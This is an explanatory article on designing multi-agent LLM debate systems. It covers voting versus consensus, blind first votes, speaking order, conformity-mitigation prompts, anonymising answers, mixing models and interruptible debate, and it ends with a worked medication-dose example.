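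More rounds of discussion before the vote didn't help. As the researchers increased the number of rounds from one to ten, accuracy fell slightly, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth. Increasing the number of agents from one to ten raised accuracy slightly. The researchers also asked agents whether they wanted to overturn the group's final answer. On StrategyQA, agents challenged it 60% less often when they could read the discussion behind it. The challenges they did make rarely improved the answer, so the extra deference did little harm here.

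The same paper recommends voting for reasoning tasks and consensus for knowledge tasks. Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points across three reasoning benchmarks, but its lead ranged from 26.4 points on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on StrategyQA. The MuSR lead looks like an artefact, because the appendix indicates that the 8B model had trouble following the instructions there under consensus, and the large gain disappeared with the 70B model, which had no such trouble. The main remaining evidence for voting is the reading test, where voting did better when the passage contained an answer and consensus did better when it didn't.

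Consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on the knowledge benchmarks, about as much as some scores varied between runs. The consensus groups also had shorter discussions, settling after 1.42 rounds on average. The voting groups took 3.38 because the program didn't let them vote before the third round. About a fifth of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed use consensus, and this evidence is little reason to prefer it or abandon it.

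### Keeping the first vote

Once the blind answers exist, a program can save and count them with almost no computation. Few designs use that count as the fallback. Kaesberg used the first agent's solution instead. *MADRA* (2025), a system that judges whether a robot's task is safe, falls back on a majority vote, but it counts the answers from the last round, after the agents have read one another's answers.

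A fallback that waits for a deadlock will hardly ever be used, since 99.9% of the turn-taking debates run by Xu and colleagues ended with a majority. It makes more sense to compare a blind vote taken before the discussion with the vote after it. If the result is the same, the split in the blind vote shows how contested it was. If the result changes, someone should find out why before trusting the second vote, which is slightly less accurate than the first in the idealised debate of Choi and colleagues.

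Some newer systems use early answers to decide whether to hold a discussion. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), two agents on different models answer without seeing each other's responses. If their answers match, the program accepts the shared answer. Otherwise they debate until they agree, get stuck, or each adopt the other's answer. Additional agents then vote, and the design keeps one group of them independent.

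In *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), a single agent first answers and criticises its own answer. A small classifier then checks the text for 41 signs of hesitation and triggers a debate only if it predicts that one will help. This method used up to 92% less text than debate normally does and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) also argues for selective debate, because a debate among equals neither helps nor hurts on average.

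All these savings make shared errors harder to catch, because a program that stops at the first match accepts them without further checks.

### Who should speak first

In the order experiment by Xu and colleagues, groups were 2.3 points more accurate when the strong agent spoke first. This supports having the best model go first, but only when agents must take turns from the start and that model is clearly better than the rest. The team tested only two orders, neither of which put the strong agent in the middle or changed from round to round.

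If a random speaking order made the strong agent equally likely to speak first or last, the group's expected accuracy would probably be 67.6%, halfway between the two measured values. Randomizing keeps a designer who doesn't know which agent is best from always using the worst order, but each discussion still has a first speaker whom the others can copy. Rotating the order in later rounds doesn't add independent answers, because by then every agent has seen the others' answers.

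*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* found that presenting finished answers in a random order during a simultaneous debate led to less agreement among agents than a fixed order, with similar accuracy. Shuffling the answers might therefore slow convergence a little without lowering accuracy.

A designer could also run the discussion twice, with the agents speaking in opposite orders, and treat a changed answer as a warning. This doubles the number of model calls, and the extra calls could instead go to a second set of agents that all answer without seeing one another's responses.

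### Telling an agent to stand its ground

Xu and colleagues also tried to improve results in the worse order, in which the strong agent speaks last, by prompting agents to have either more or less agreeable personalities, that is, to be more or less willing to accommodate others. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
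| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Both weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Both weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent less, weak agents more agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |

The first prompt restored nearly half of the influence that the strong agent had lost by speaking last. The group reached 68.1% accuracy, slightly below the 68.8% it achieved without a prompt when the strong agent went first. Giving the same prompt to the weak agents lowered accuracy. That drop is almost four times its standard error, but it isn't reported as significant because the statistical tests could detect only improvements.

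The combination in the last row gave the strong agent the most influence but produced only half the gain in accuracy. The group seems to lose something useful when weak agents give way too easily.

The team ran the same experiment with extraversion, and the results suggest that part of these effects comes from adding any prompt. A side lost 3 to 4 points of influence whether the researchers made it more extraverted or less. Making the weak agents more agreeable reduced their influence by about the same amount, so that drop may have had nothing to do with agreeableness. Testing a neutral prompt of similar length would have settled this.

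### The price of resistance

One prompt helped the strong agent and hurt the weak ones because an agent that yields to other agents less often keeps more of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured both effects in 23 open models.

Each model first answered a question alone and was then told that several peers all agreed on another answer. Resistance is the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Resistance was 74.9% and Receptivity was 59.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, Resistance was 17.8% and Receptivity was 94.3%. Models follow the group more when they are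 less able to check an answer for themselves.

The team then tested six ways to make models conform less, four of them from earlier papers. The table gives the changes on MMLU in percentage points.

| Method | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
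| Reasoning first, all subjects | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods require an immediate answer, and each increases Resistance but reduces Receptivity. This includes Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo designed to avoid that tradeoff by telling the model to change its answer only for a reason it can state.

The paper describes the results as a single frontier because a straight line fits the averages for these methods and the untreated models well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.90 depending on the benchmark. But the line is fitted to only six points, and it obscures a practical difference between two of the methods. On MMLU, Question Distillation gained about as much Resistance as Anchored Reconsideration but lost about half as much Receptivity.

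Whether the trade is worth making depends on the company an agent keeps. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the agent is right and its peers are wrong, and $b$ the share on which it is wrong and they are right. A prompt that adds $\Delta R$ to Resistance and takes $\Delta C$ from Receptivity makes the agent more accurate only if

$$a\,\Delta R > b\,\Delta C.$$

For Reflection on MMLU, $a$ has to be at least 1.9 times $b$.

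This could explain the results on agreeableness. Given the average accuracies in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, if errors were independent, the strong model would be right and the weak one wrong on 37% of the questions, and the reverse would be true on 16%. For the strong agent, $a$ is more than twice $b$, so stubbornness can help. For a weak agent facing the strong one, the ratio is reversed. Shared errors would lower both percentages by the same number of percentage points, which would increase the ratio between them.

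A dissenting agent helps in some cases, but nobody can guarantee in advance that it will be right. When one peer gave the right answer, models gave up 15.3% of their right MMLU answers for the majority's wrong one, down from 22.8%. Devil's Advocate instead adds a peer with a different wrong answer, and its effect on Resistance was too small to distinguish from zero.

Asking the model to reason through the question first was the only method that improved both measures, though both gains on MMLU overall could be due to chance. In 20 of the 57 MMLU subjects, mostly mathematics and physical science, a model can work out the answer. Reasoning first raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 in those subjects, but made no clear difference in the others. Hussain and Nielbo drew this distinction after seeing a similar pattern across benchmarks, but an outside rater who knew only the written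 criterion sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions that these models usually get wrong, reasoning first improved one measure but worsened the other, as the other methods did.

The models in this test had already seen their peers' answers when they began to reason. Hussain and Nielbo advise designers to have agents derive an answer before they see their peers' answers, but they didn't test this. The advice is plausible because, in forced-answer experiments by Batra and colleagues, agents that had read their peers' responses often favoured a new answer before writing any reasoning. Agents that write a blind draft with full working already follow this advice.

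The peers were scripted, unanimous and spoke only once, so the size of the trade-off may be different in a live discussion.

### Hiding who wrote what

Removing names leaves the content of the messages alone. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, extend their earlier theory, in which an agent adds weight to every answer it reads. Here an agent's own previous answer adds $w_{\text{self}}$ and a peer's adds $w_{\text{peer}}$. If $\alpha_{\text{self}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ are the weights the agent already had on the two competing answers, and $S$ is the new total, then

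$$P(\text{adopt}) - P(\text{keep}) = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{S}.$$

Suppose an agent gives its own answer a weight of 3 and its peer's a weight of 2. If it adds 1 to its own answer's weight and 4 to its peer's, the weights become 4 and 6, and it adopts the peer's answer 60% of the time. If it adds 1 to each, the weights become 4 and 3, and it adopts the peer's answer 43% of the time.

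Researchers deleted the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own, so that it would weigh its own answer and its peer's equally. The test used simultaneous debates among five copies of a model, each of which saw one peer. With labels, Qwen2.5-32B resolved disagreements on medical questions by adopting the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and keeping its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. The labels biased agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

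Agents also became better at choosing when to switch answers. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate of helpful corrections fell by only 14.9%. This is a much better balance than the prompts in the previous experiment achieved, but it is a favourable example, and the two rates started from different levels. In most of the other combinations, harmful switches also fell proportionally more than helpful ones.

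Batra and colleagues found that agents, including copies of Llama-3.1-8B, shifted towards whichever text was labelled as their own. In the anonymisation study, labels had the opposite effect on the same model, making it favour its peer. The studies used different prompts and numbers of peers, and either difference might explain the opposite results. In both studies, labels affected the agents' answers independently of the text's content, which is a good reason to remove them.

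Anonymity is a drawback when one agent is more reliable than the others, because they can't take that into account. It also doesn't hide how many agents agree, so three matching answers without names still look like a majority.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, uses a similar procedure with human experts. The experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends the answers back without names, and the experts revise. The unlabelled debates differ mainly in that each agent read one peer instead of the whole panel.

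### Different models instead of copies

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate designs on four models and nine benchmarks in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* No design beat a single agent that reasoned step by step in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The procedure by Du and colleagues beat the single agent in 5 combinations and lost to it in 15. On GPT-4o-mini, a vote among independent attempts beat that procedure on six of the seven benchmarks where voting was possible. After these poor results, Zhang, Cui and colleagues proposed mixing models.

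Their remedy, Heter-MAD, picks a model at random from a pool each time an agent responds. With two models, this beat the average of the single-model debates by 2.7 to 8.2%, but it didn't always beat the better model on its own. Beating the average is a weak test, because if one model's debates score 60% and another's 80%, a mixture that scores 74% passes, yet anyone who knows which model is better would do better to use that model alone.

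*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) used the stricter comparison on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Mixed groups usually scored between the worst and best single-model groups, and only occasionally above the best.

Mixing model families protects the value of the blind vote. With the correlations in *SynthAVE*, three agents from the same family count as 1.46 effective voters, and three from different families count as 1.79. A weak third model can easily cancel out this gain. Niu and Zhang (2026), in *ARMOR-MAD*, mix models and also vary how each question is handled, because a fixed debate among similar agents can amplify the errors they share.

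### Interrupting an error

Agents taking turns normally have to wait for a speaker to finish, even if the first sentence is wrong. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) releases each message one sentence at a time. After every sentence, the listeners rate from 0 to 9 how urgently they need to speak. Among those that want to interrupt, the one with the highest rating takes over, and the program discards the rest of the original message.

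The team used three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. It gave the agents prepared answers so that one or two of them started wrong, and all three could read those answers from the beginning. In a second condition, agents bid for the next turn but couldn't interrupt.

| | Accuracy: two wrong, one right | Accuracy: one wrong, two right | Break-even |
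|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 37.2% | 68.7% | 54% |
| Bidding for turns | 43.7% | 73.8% | 63% |
| Bidding and interruptions | 49.5% | 79.2% | 70% |

Interruptions added 5 to 6 points to the gain from bidding. In the second column, a simple vote on the starting answers would have scored 100%, while even the best discussion got a fifth of the cases wrong. In the first column, the same vote would have been wrong, or tied if the two wrong answers differed.

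The break-even column, which is not in the paper, combines the two. If the initial majority is right in more than this share of split votes, keeping the initial vote is better than discussing. For a discussion that scores $w$ after a wrong majority and $r$ after a right one, the share is

$$f = \frac{w}{1 - r + w}.$$

If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 70% of their split votes, so even the interruptible debate would only match a majority vote.

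When two agents had started out wrong, interruptions corrected a listener in 15.2% of cases and misled one in 7.1%. Late in the discussion, agents with wrong answers sometimes interrupted more successfully than agents with right ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, because every listener writes a new plan after each sentence, and the 500-token limit on the discussion covers only public text.

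Relying on a model's untrained judgment of when to interrupt is risky. In a guessing game in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), pairs succeeded 74.3% of the time without interruptions, 71.0% with interruptions at random moments, and 50.0% when the listener was prompted to decide when to interrupt. When the listener was trained to predict useful moments to interrupt, pairs again succeeded 74.3% of the time, with about a quarter less communication.

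### A worked example

Some questions have an answer that agents can work out. For example, a patient takes 40 mg of a drug a day for five days, then reduces the daily dose by 5 mg every three days until it reaches zero. How many 5 mg tablets does the whole course need?

1. Agents A, B and C, on models from three companies, answer blind and show their working. A answers 124, while B and C answer 121.
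2. The program records a vote of two to one for 121. If all three had agreed, it would have stopped here.
3. Each agent receives all three solutions, including its own, without names and in random order. A's list of doses ends with three days at 5 mg. The lists by B and C stop at 10 mg.
4. The agents answer once more without seeing each other's new answers, and all three now say 124.
5. Because the second vote differs from the first, the program calculates the total itself: 8 × 5 tablets for the first five days and 3 × (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) for the rest, which makes 124. It returns that answer, together with both votes.

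If there is no such check, the designer can measure $w$ and $r$ on questions with known answers and keep the first vote if its majorities are right often enough. The unanimous second vote shouldn't count as three confirmations, because only A found the answer independently.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Blind drafts | Tested against turn-taking in *Voting or Consensus?*, on one benchmark |
| Three different models | Tested, with mixed results |
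| Full working before reading peers | Inference from Hussain and Nielbo, whose models reasoned after seeing peers |
| Stopping when blind answers match | Part of *HCP-MAD*, with two agents |
| Removing names | Tested with one peer per agent |
| Random order | Tested, with no gain in accuracy |
| Only one exchange | Inference from a weak downward trend over more rounds |
| Checking when the two votes differ | Inference |

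The procedure takes three model calls if the agents agree immediately and six if they don't. A fair test of the whole procedure would compare it with a simple vote among six independent answers, and with three agents that reconsider their answers without seeing each other's before the same final check.
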